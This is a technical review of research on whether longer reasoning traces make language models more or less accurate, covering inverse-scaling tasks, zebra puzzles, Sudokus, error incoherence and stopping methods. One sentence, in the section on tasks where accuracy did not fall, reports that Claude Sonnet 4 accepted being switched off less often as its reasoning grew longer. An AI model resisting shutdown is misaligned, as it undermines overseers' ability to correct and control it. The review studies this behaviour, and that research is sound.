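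A good example gives the model a check on its prediction that it otherwise lacks, and more reasoning did not make up for a bad example. The researchers changed the data so that more study was associated with higher grades overall but lower grades within each group of students. Errors were between 0.2 and 0.25 when the examples came from the same group as the student, and between 1.2 and 1.5 when they came from a different group. Neither range changed noticeably as traces grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens.

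Gema and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt, either directly or through a hint, that study hours matter most. Errors still grew with reasoning length for every model they tested except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The models now relied too heavily on study hours, so a shift towards sleep and stress can't fully explain why accuracy falls with longer reasoning.

### Zebra puzzles

Logic puzzles require search, unlike counting, and allow the solver to check an answer, unlike grade prediction. A zebra puzzle describes people in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite drink and so on, and gives clues such as which person is next to which. The solver must work out one person's position. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles from the BIG-Bench Extra Hard benchmark, with grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8.

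They estimated that each deduction takes about 100 tokens, so filling the 64 cells of the largest grid would take about 6,400. This is well within the reasoning limit of about 16,000 tokens, but it assumes that the solver never backtracks. A model that makes mistakes and has to revise them may need many more.

In the natural setup, accuracy fell with reasoning length for all nine models. In the controlled setup, according to the researchers' summary, it rose for the three Claude models and o3-mini and was noisy for most of the others. But they also report that Opus 4's accuracy improved at first, then declined, then recovered at the longest lengths. They describe R1's accuracy as clearly declining in one passage and as flat to noisy in another.

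Such details are unreliable because there are only 50 puzzles per grid size on average. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about ±14 percentage points. The researchers suggest that Opus 4's dip and recovery come from competing strategies, but noise could also produce them.

If longer reasoning made models worse at zebra puzzles, the controlled curves should have fallen too. The decline in the natural curves may have another cause, such as confusion that leads to both longer reasoning and more errors. Gema and colleagues instead conclude that models allocate their own reasoning badly and that an external budget may help by keeping them from exploring without direction.

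Some puzzles also contain distracting clues, but the 8 by 8 puzzles do not, because the clues would have made the prompts too long. Several models did better with more reasoning on the 8 by 8 puzzles, even where they did worse with more reasoning on smaller grids. The distracting clues might cause the decline, but the 8 by 8 puzzles are also the largest, and a larger puzzle gives a model more to work out with additional reasoning.

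The researchers compared the shortest and longest traces for the same puzzle. In the short ones, the model mostly proceeded from clue to clue. In the long ones, it tried many arrangements, particularly after a contradiction, and repeatedly reconsidered its earlier deductions. In one 8 by 8 puzzle, a 6,205-token run gave the right answer and a 21,774-token run gave a wrong one.

The long run shows where the search failed. The clues place the squash player, the person who likes fishing and the supporter of the Tennessee Titans next to each other in that order, and their correct positions are 6, 7 and 8. The model considered these positions in its trace and again in its written answer, where it rejected them because the person at 6 already had dancing and the person at 7 already had tennis. But dancing and fishing are hobbies, squash and tennis are sports, and one person can have one of each.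 The model next tried positions 5, 6 and 7, which fails because the person at 6 would have two hobbies, and finally settled on 3, 4 and 5.

This is an externalized search with a faulty check. The model proposed the right candidate, compared it with what it knew and wrongly ruled it out. More tokens could have helped only if the model had returned to that candidate and checked it correctly. A single example can't show how common this failure is. It differs from the failure in the counting trace, where the check passed both the right answer and the wrong one.

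### Tasks where accuracy did not fall

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce a decline, so the results show that inverse scaling exists but not how often it occurs. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four existing sets of arithmetic word problems: MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. From GSM-IC they kept only the hardest distractors, which mention the same people and topic as the problem and contain numbers close to the right answer. On all four sets, each model's accuracy changed very little, if at all, with reasoning length.

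These results provide little evidence about very long traces, though, because the models used fewer than 1,000 tokens on the arithmetic problems despite much larger budgets. The flat curves are therefore compatible with the drop in accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues found on GSM8K when they forced a small model to write far longer traces.

An older contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which analysed the entries, proposed four causes:

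- preferring memorized text to the instructions in the prompt
- imitating undesirable patterns in the training data
- answering an easier task that distracts from the real one
- following examples that are correct but misleading

Gema and colleagues ran nine of these tasks on the same three models. Most curves were flat or rising. All three models improved with more reasoning on a task that asks for an exact copy of an ungrammatical sentence. On a task that redefines a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, Sonnet 4 improved while the other two stayed about level. The result closest to a decline was Sonnet 4's on a task that requires completing a well-known phrase in an unusual way. Its accuracy dropped when reasoning was turned on, then stayed level as the reasoning got longer.

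A weakness that grows with model size therefore need not grow with reasoning length. The researchers also tried 15 sets of questions about AI risk. Most trends were flat or noisy as reasoning grew longer, although Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off less often.

### Using every fact or misjudging the difficulty

Gema and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors on counting questions. The first is that models try to use all the information in the prompt. They say this is often desirable, since a careful solver should consider every fact, but that a model that reasons for longer has more opportunities to focus on an irrelevant one. The second is that models mistake an easy question for a hard one because it is worded like hard questions.

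Three further kinds of distractor, about the behaviour of language models, cognitive biases and philosophy, had little effect on accuracy. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 remained nearly perfect at all reasoning lengths, and the largest drop for any of these kinds was about two percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that models simply try to use everything in the prompt, since any distractor should then do harm. One distractor claimed that about 90% of language models would agree with a user who thinks there are four items, which gave a specific wrong answer that a model trying to use every fact could easily have adopted. Sonnet 4 had lost accuracy on mathematical distractors, so the difference does not come from testing models that are harder to distract.

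Python code caused large errors, although it is as unrelated to fruit as philosophy is. This counts against Gema and colleagues' conclusion that models can ignore distractors from an unrelated domain. Mathematical riddles and code both look like problems to solve, which fits the second explanation better. The paradox variant, where extra distractors raised accuracy, also fits it better, as do the arithmetic results. In GSM-IC, the distractors are easy and the real question already needs a calculation, so a model has less reason to infer that it has missed something.

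Misjudged difficulty does not fully explain the wrong answers. A model could treat a question as hard, reason about it at length and still answer 2. To answer wrongly, it also needs a reason to reject 2 and another number to replace it. In the trace about the games, the word "calculate" provided the reason, and the percentages provided the number. The two explanations may therefore describe successive parts of the same error.

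An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only the end of the prompt. Adding that the question is easy should lead a model that had misjudged the difficulty to stop early and answer 2. Adding instead that some of the information is irrelevant should help a model that tries to use every fact. Asking how many fruits there are, without the word "calculate", would test whether the models are following a convention of school problems, where the numbers given are usually needed.

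### What a search would have done

On the counting test, the Claude models' traces grew with the number of distractors. The one obvious candidate answer is right, so an ideal search should pass easily with a short trace that distractors hardly lengthen. Opus 4's accuracy started near 100% and fell with more tokens, whereas an ideal search would recover from distraction as its budget grew.

A search with a faulty check could behave this way. If so, accuracy should fall mainly on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A zebra puzzle solution is easy to check against the clues, but it is hard to check a predicted grade or a guess about what an oddly worded counting question means. In the controlled setup, the Claude models improved on the zebra puzzles and mostly declined on the other two tasks, as this explanation predicts.

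Differences in starting accuracy could explain part of the pattern more simply. Accuracy on the counting questions began near 100%, so it could only stay level or fall, while the zebra puzzles left plenty of room for improvement. This doesn't explain the grade-prediction result. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions correlated only 0.30 with the actual grades, so they could have improved a lot, but they became worse.

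## Whether long reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them

Wrong answers tend to come with long traces. On the four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The extra text may have caused the errors, or confusion on a particular run may have caused both the extra text and the error, in which case stopping the model earlier would not help. An online commenter raised the second possibility as an objection to Gema and colleagues' inverse-scaling results, since runs with the same token budget can still differ in length.

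The objection applies fully to the natural setup, which sorts runs by length. It is much weaker against the controlled setup, where the average at every reasoning budget includes the confused runs. Confusion on individual runs therefore can't fully explain why the Claude models lost accuracy on the counting questions, since they did so in both setups. It may explain DeepSeek R1's loss, which was clear only in the natural setup.

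### A perfect search shows the same decline

Suppose a model reasons in blocks of 1,000 tokens. Each block has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer, and the model always recognizes it and stops. A run that hasn't reached the answer after five blocks ends and counts as wrong.

| Block in which the run ends | Share of runs | Accuracy of these runs | Accuracy of all runs with the cap at this block |
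|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 100% | 51% |
| 3 | 15% | 100% | 66% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 76% |
| 5 | 24% | 30% | 83% |

Accuracy drops from 100% to 30% as natural length increases, even though raising the cap always raises accuracy and no run loses a right answer. So a decline with natural length is not evidence against search, whereas a decline under controlled length is evidence against this kind of search, though a search with a faulty check could still produce it. On the zebra puzzles, the Claude models' accuracy fell with natural length and mostly rose with the assigned budget, as the table shows.

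Leaving out the runs that hit the cap removes the decline in this example, but even without a cap, long reasoning can appear to cause errors when it doesn't. Suppose half of the runs misread the question at the start. In each block, the other runs have a 30% chance of finding the right answer, while the misreading runs have a 10% chance of settling on a wrong one. Of the runs that end in the first block, 75% are right, compared with 52% in the fifth and 24% in the tenth. Accuracy falls because the misreading runs take longer to finish and so make up a growing share of the runs still going.

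### The shortest and longest of twenty runs

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) drew 20 answers to each question from four open-weight reasoning models, then compared the shortest, the longest and a random run for the same question. The table gives average accuracy on 90 problems from three mathematics competitions.

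| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

An early misreading could explain these gaps, and so could extra text that spoils good answers. Question difficulty can't explain them, because every column covers the same questions. The cap can't either, because the researchers left out runs that had not finished within it.

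Harder questions still needed longer traces. The R1-distilled model's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the problems and 14,400 on the hardest third. The advantage of short runs also did not hold on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, where all four models' wrong answers were about as long as their right ones or slightly shorter.

Hassid and colleagues conclude that longer thinking can degrade results. Choosing the shortest of 20 runs doesn't test this, because it selects among finished runs without shortening any of them. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten traces per question, and it scored 57.9% on the competition problems, compared with 56.3% after training on random traces. But the short traces were probably right more often, which could explain the small gain.

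*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that very short runs do badly too. On questions that a model sometimes solves, accuracy peaked at lengths near or slightly below the average for right answers to that question. Part of this peak comes from the method, which measures each run's length relative to that average.

### Scattered errors in longer runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied what kind of errors accompany long reasoning. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into bias, a consistent pull towards one wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between runs:

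error = bias² + variance.

They call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction. Their main results use a version based on probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f).

Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's probability for each option on one run, and f̄ is the normalized geometric mean of f over all runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A version with squared distances gave similar results and is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a model is right in 40% of runs on a four-option question. If all its wrong runs choose the same option, the squared version gives a bias² of 0.72 and a variance of 0.48, so incoherence is 40%. If the wrong runs spread evenly over the three other options,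 bias² is 0.48 and variance is 0.72, so incoherence is 60%.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models all had higher incoherence on questions where they reasoned longer. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues next split the runs on each GPQA question at the median length. The longer half was still considerably more incoherent, with nearly the same average accuracy. (Hassid and colleagues' gaps on GPQA Diamond came mostly from the single longest run, and averaging over half the runs would dilute that loss.)

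Assigned budgets had a much smaller effect, and in the opposite direction. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give models more room to backtrack and correct errors, but they did not test a mechanism.

The two results differ so much because sorting by natural length separates runs by what happened in them, while a larger budget gives every run more room to reason. Runs that follow the model's usual route to an answer are short and alike, but other runs leave that route in many different ways and take longer. If length itself caused incoherence, larger budgets should have raised it too. The paper relies largely on comparisons by natural length for its prediction that advanced AI systems on long tasks will fail inconsistently, more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit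 of a wrong goal.

Another controlled comparison suggests that length does not cause scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree. Agreement rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, for example from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. It also rose when the comparison was limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, in all nine combinations with enough such problems. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction. The study also compared only some reasoning with none, so scatter could still grow in very long traces, as Ghosal and colleagues found when they forced models to continue.

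### Mistakes that come before the length

If confusion causes both length and error, it should begin before the trace becomes long. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for where it began in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's traces on competition problems. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human verification, to judge whether each paragraph introduced an error that ruled out the right answer. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces contained exactly one invalid paragraph. After the mistake, the model often wrote many more paragraphs that followed sensibly from it, which Zhu and colleagues call an "epistemic spiral".

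Measuring a mistake's position as a share of the trace exaggerates how early it comes. A mistake at token 2,000 is halfway through a 4,000-token trace but only an eighth of the way through a 16,000-token one. If mistakes make traces grow, they will appear to come early wherever they occur. It still matters whether the mistake comes before the extra length, because a cap imposed after the mistake would save tokens without correcting the answer.

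Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue several times from the last valid paragraph of failed traces. In more than 20% of these traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In those cases the model could solve the problem from that point but had made a wrong step after it, much like the stuck solver Gomes and colleagues described.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) shows more directly that an early mistake can cause a wrong answer. Its experiment slightly altered a correct conclusion and made it the opening step of a new trace. Accuracy was much lower than when the opening step was correct, even though the next word was "Alternatively", a cue to try something else.

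Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested whether a failed attempt harms the reasoning that follows it. They drew 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models and found that, among traces for the same question, shorter ones were usually more accurate. The share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors better than length did. They then took wrong traces from DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, cut each just before or just after a failed attempt, and had the model continue from the cut eight times.

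| Model and attempt | Failed attempt kept | Removed | Replaced by a short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias later reasoning. Some of the gain would appear even if the failed attempts were harmless, because all these traces had ended wrong. A team that goes on to lose a match has, on average, worse chances at half-time than at kick-off. Similarly, a trace that ends wrong tends to have a lower chance of success at a later point than at an earlier one. To measure the harm, the researchers would have to choose traces without looking at how they ended.

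The summaries are more informative about search, because an ideal search benefits from a record of what it has tried. Neither model did better with the summary than with no record, and gpt-oss-120b did clearly worse with it after its first failed attempt.

### Following the same traces over time

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoided this selection problem. They tested six small reasoning models. Every 512 tokens, they copied the trace, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original trace continued undisturbed.

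Accuracy curves often average over the traces still running at each length. Suppose three of four traces have the right answer, and two of those three stop. Accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin separate this effect from real changes. If A(T) is the accuracy of the forced answers at T tokens, the change in the curve between T and a later length T′ is the sum of two terms:

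- **Within traces:** A(T′) − A(T), both for the traces still running at T′.
- **Selection:** A(T) for the traces still running at T′, minus A(T) for all traces still running at T.

These are some of their results on MATH-500 in percentage points, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens except in the last row.

| Model | Change in the curve | Within traces | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
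| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Selection caused every fall in the curve. The traces still running gained accuracy in every row, though the gain in the last row could be due to chance. The pattern from the capped-search example also appears in these data. When traces were sorted by natural length, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell by 9.1 points per 512 tokens, but it fell by only 2.4 points among traces that ended by themselves.

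Some harm remained when Zhou, Rong and Lin chose points without regard to how the trace ended. They took 379 points where the 1.5B model had a right answer and let it continue four times from each. On average it lost the answer 3.6% of the time (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%). It kept the answer in all four continuations from 348 of the 379 points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

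The model could also recover from a planted mistake. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed there was an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it continued reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The model had already worked out the right answer by then, whereas a false opening step leaves nothing in the trace to contradict it. This suggests that the model can catch a mistake when the trace contains something to check it against.

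In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues argue that the harm is greater. They forced a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model to reason at different lengths on 60 AIME problems and found that accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens. They take a similar decline in naturally long runs as confirmation, but those runs are open to the confusion objection. Their counts also conflict with their accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onwards, they report 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, which would mean 55 fewer solved problems out of 60, but an accuracy drop of only 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

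### Whether a model can tell when to stop

Models often keep writing after reaching the right answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found this in more than half of the correct MATH-500 responses from three small models. In one example, a model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. Because they counted only correct responses, this measures wasted text, not how often models abandon a right answer.

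They argue that models can nevertheless identify when to stop reasoning. Their program tracks several unfinished traces and keeps those whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its average reasoning from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. In the retained traces, the token that ends the reasoning usually ranked first among the candidates when it appeared. But the program chooses among whole lines of reasoning, so the gain may come from selecting better lines rather than from stopping at a better point.

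Deciding when to stop a trace requires comparing the probability that the current answer is right with the probability that the final answer will be. Zhou, Rong and Lin point out that many predictors estimate only the second. Two traces can both have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer while their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, so stopping now helps the first trace and hurts the second. In their experiment, even a program that used the right answers to stop each trace at its best point raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model.

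Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, shortened Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning traces by shifting the model's internal activations at each paragraph break in a direction that made a new check less likely. This removed 45.8% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500 it removed 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3 points, and on competition problems accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size up to 235 billion parameters. Although naturally shorter runs are more accurate on such problems, shortening runs this way lowered accuracy. The intervention may also have hurt accuracy in ways unrelated to length, since the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its runs on hard problems.

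The activations carry some information about when a check is worthwhile. Given the activations at paragraph breaks, a simple classifier ranked a break before a useful check above another break 84% of the time. Vitenko tried twice to use such differences in the activations to preserve the useful checks, but neither attempt improved the trade-off between length and accuracy.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

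To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would extend the same unfinished trace by different amounts, chosen at random.

1. The model answers a question with no limit in its prompt, and the experimenter saves the trace at fixed intervals, whatever happens later.
2. At each saved point, the experimenter records the answer the model would give if stopped, whether the right answer has appeared, and whether the reasoning already contains a mistake.
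3. The software makes copies of the saved text and randomly assigns each one to stop at once or to continue up to a cap, such as 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 more tokens.
4. The experimenter compares only copies of the same text.

Software has to enforce caps on reasoning length, because a model may not follow a limit given in the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), prompting for 256 tokens of reasoning produced 433, and prompting for more had no detectable effect on accuracy.

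The copies share any confusion from before the saved point, so it can't explain a difference between them. If the copies with higher caps are less accurate, the additional text caused the errors. If they are equally or more accurate, long traces accompany errors without causing them. The recorded state would also help show whether the model is searching. If the answer at the saved point is wrong, a model that searches should reach the right answer more often as the cap rises, while a model that only elaborates an early mistake should stay wrong at every cap.

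Zhou, Rong and Lin tested part of this design with their continuations, but they started only from right answers and used a small model on ordinary mathematics problems. The full design needs a model whose trace outsiders can save and resume, which rules out the Claude models that lost accuracy under assigned budgets. DeepSeek R1 would be a good candidate. Its accuracy dropped on Gema and colleagues' counting questions, and random caps on its reasoning could show how much of that drop the extra text caused.

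## Puzzles of adjustable difficulty: does reasoning length follow the search required?

If a reasoning trace is a search, its length should depend on how much searching the problem takes. Puzzles test this better than competition problems, for which nobody can say how many candidates a solver has to try. An experimenter can choose a puzzle's difficulty, check each answer exactly and count how often an ordinary solver has to backtrack. On logic grids and Sudokus, reasoning length rises with that count. But it also rises on tasks that take many steps and no search, and on some puzzles it falls at the difficulty where models start to fail.

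### Logic grids and solver conflicts

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested language models on 1,000 zebra puzzles, the type of puzzle on which the Claude models mostly improved with larger token budgets. Each puzzle has N houses and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has N values, one for each house, so there are N! ways to place them, and for the whole grid

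configurations = (N!)ᴹ.

N and M both ranged from 2 to 6, so a puzzle had between 4 and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ possible configurations. A program made each puzzle by filling in a grid at random, listing true clues about it, and removing clues as long as the rest still allowed only one solution. In general, zebra puzzles are at least as hard as completing a Latin square, the puzzle Gomes and colleagues used to study backtracking.

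The number of configurations overstates how much work a puzzle takes, because one clue can rule out most of them. In a puzzle with six houses, learning that the tea drinker lives in house 3 removes five-sixths of the configurations. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran Z3, a constraint solver, 32 times on each puzzle and recorded the average number of conflicts. A conflict occurs when the solver's choices contradict each other and it has to go back and revise one. If a puzzle causes no conflicts, a solver can usually complete it by drawing one conclusion after another.

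The table shows the share of puzzles that models solved completely, by number of configurations.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1-preview, an earlier version of o1 | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, at least one of 128 attempts right | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |

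These models date from 2024 and January 2025, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The o1 figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers ran o1 three times and took the best result. Giving GPT-4o 128 independent attempts nearly closes the gap on small grids but hardly helps on the largest, where right answers are too rare among the samples.

GPT-4o also gained little from checking its answers, although a zebra puzzle solution is easy to check against the clues. Asking it to review its answers raised its overall accuracy from 31.7% to 33.0%, and a second review lowered it to 32.1%. When the researchers told it truthfully whether each answer was right, accuracy reached only 34.8%, which means it corrected about 31 of the 683 puzzles it had originally got wrong.

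o1-preview used an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, about ten times as many as GPT-4o wrote in its visible reasoning. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, it used roughly 400 tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its reasoning length stopped growing. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model had reached its maximum reasoning capacity.

A search would add a steady amount of reasoning length per conflict if each conflict corresponded to one candidate that the model proposed, checked and abandoned. But larger grids also tend to have more conflicts. A 6 by 6 grid has more clues to read than a 2 by 2 grid, and 36 cells to fill instead of four. Reasoning length would rise with conflicts even if the model never tried a wrong value. Comparing puzzles of the same size with different numbers of conflicts would separate the two explanations.

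The plateau is also ambiguous. If the puzzles require more and more search but the trace stops getting longer, a model that searches must be stopping with candidates untried. But the trace would also level off if the model only worked through the clues a fixed number of times.

### Puzzles with up to 1,200 conflicts

In *SMTrap*, a paper on overloading reasoning models, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning length over a much wider range of conflicts. They generated random Sudokus and zebra puzzles, counted the conflicts Z3 ran into on each, and sorted the puzzles into 12 levels, from 0–100 conflicts to 1,100–1,200. They then gave 30 puzzles from each level to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three times each.

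For all three models and both kinds of puzzle, output got longer as the number of conflicts increased, though not at every step. The number of conflicts predicted length better than other solver statistics, such as the number of choices Z3 made. A standard Sudoku has 81 cells however hard it is, so grid size is less likely to explain the longer output here than in *ZebraLogic*.

According to Yang, Feng and colleagues, the plateau that Lin and colleagues found appeared among puzzles with fewer than 80 conflicts, all of which would fall in the lowest of the 12 levels. The newer measurement therefore can't show whether current models have a similar plateau around 30 conflicts, but it does show that their output keeps growing at much higher counts. This growth need not be proportional to the number of conflicts. It could hardly be proportional at o1-preview's rate, because a puzzle with 1,000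 conflicts would then take 400,000 tokens.

The researchers also classified the contents of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces on 200 Sudokus and 200 zebra puzzles. They looked for four activities: proposing a value, checking a constraint, reaching a contradiction and revising a failed branch. Together these made up 85.2% of the Sudoku traces and 96% of the zebra traces, and traces for puzzles with more conflicts contained more of these activities.

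This is fairly direct evidence of externalized search, because the traces contain the parts of a search and contain more of them when an ordinary solver has to backtrack more. Yang, Feng and colleagues also report that the number of these activities correlates strongly with trace length, but that adds little, because longer traces are bound to contain more of them if nearly all of a trace consists of them. Their classification identifies what a passage is doing, but only checking the individual steps can establish whether it is done correctly. They also measured length rather than accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the additional search found more solutions.

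### Many steps and nothing to search for

Long traces are not always searches. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied tasks that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. For example, an automaton can check whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s using two states, "even" and "odd", and five transitions, one per digit. The number of transitions is the run length. A longer string increases the run length without adding states, and a task with more possible values adds states without increasing the run length.

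The researchers used ten tasks of this kind, including tracking objects as people swap them, following directions on a grid and evaluating nested true-or-false expressions. They tested 15 models, six of them reasoning models. For each model at each difficulty level, they grouped answers by natural length and found the length at which accuracy peaked.

Across models, this best length had an average correlation of about 0.8 with run length but only 0.23 with the number of states. For DeepSeek R1, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.22. The correlation with the number of states varied widely between models, from −0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

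Step-by-step execution explains this pattern better than search does. The length of execution depends on the number of steps, so if writing down one swap takes 20 tokens, following an object through ten swaps takes 200, whether the object could be in three places or seven. A solver that searched would need more tokens with seven places because it would have more alternatives to try at each step.

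However, these tasks don't require search, since each pair of state and symbol leads to only one next state. The study therefore shows that models write long traces when a task has many steps, but not that they fail to search when a task requires it. It also uses traces at the length the models produced on their own, so the peak doesn't show that lengthening a short trace would improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues did use the peak to filter answers. They predicted the best length from the task's run length and number of states, then kept only answers whose traces were close to that length, which raised R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0% and o3-mini's from 96.3% to 97.5%.

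*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.2, on simple tasks such as deciding which of two symbols appears more often in a string. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens grew linearly with problem size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the model used far fewer tokens, and the number often leveled off as the problems grew.

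Tents is a puzzle that can require search. The solver places tents next to trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and each row and column contains a specified number of tents. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) found that on solvable Tents puzzles, too, reasoning length generally grew linearly with puzzle size. The length of a blind tree search would grow exponentially, so the models were probably settling most cells by deduction, or succeeding mainly on puzzles that needed little backtracking.

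### Shrinking effort near the point of collapse

The best-known experiment of this type comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
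- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an otherwise similar model without reasoning training. Each model generated 25 answers for each puzzle size, of up to 64,000 tokens each, and simulators checked every move.

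On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, accuracy dropped to zero for both kinds of model.

Reasoning length first rose with puzzle size, then began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An ideal search that had not found a solution would instead continue until it ran out of candidates or budget, so its longest traces should be on the puzzles it fails to solve.

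Tower of Hanoi is an odd test of search, though, because a simple rule gives every move. River Crossing does require search, but small puzzles leave little to explore. With three pairs, six people and a boat are each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, some of them illegal, and the solution takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but on the three-pair River Crossing it typically made an illegal move by about the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, familiarity affects accuracy more than either the number of moves or the amount of search.

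The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers conclude that models have trouble executing steps as well as finding them. That is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm produces the moves directly. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and undoes the ones that fail, so a model that followed it would still have had to search.

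### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In the most widely discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the experiment's design caused the apparent collapse. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

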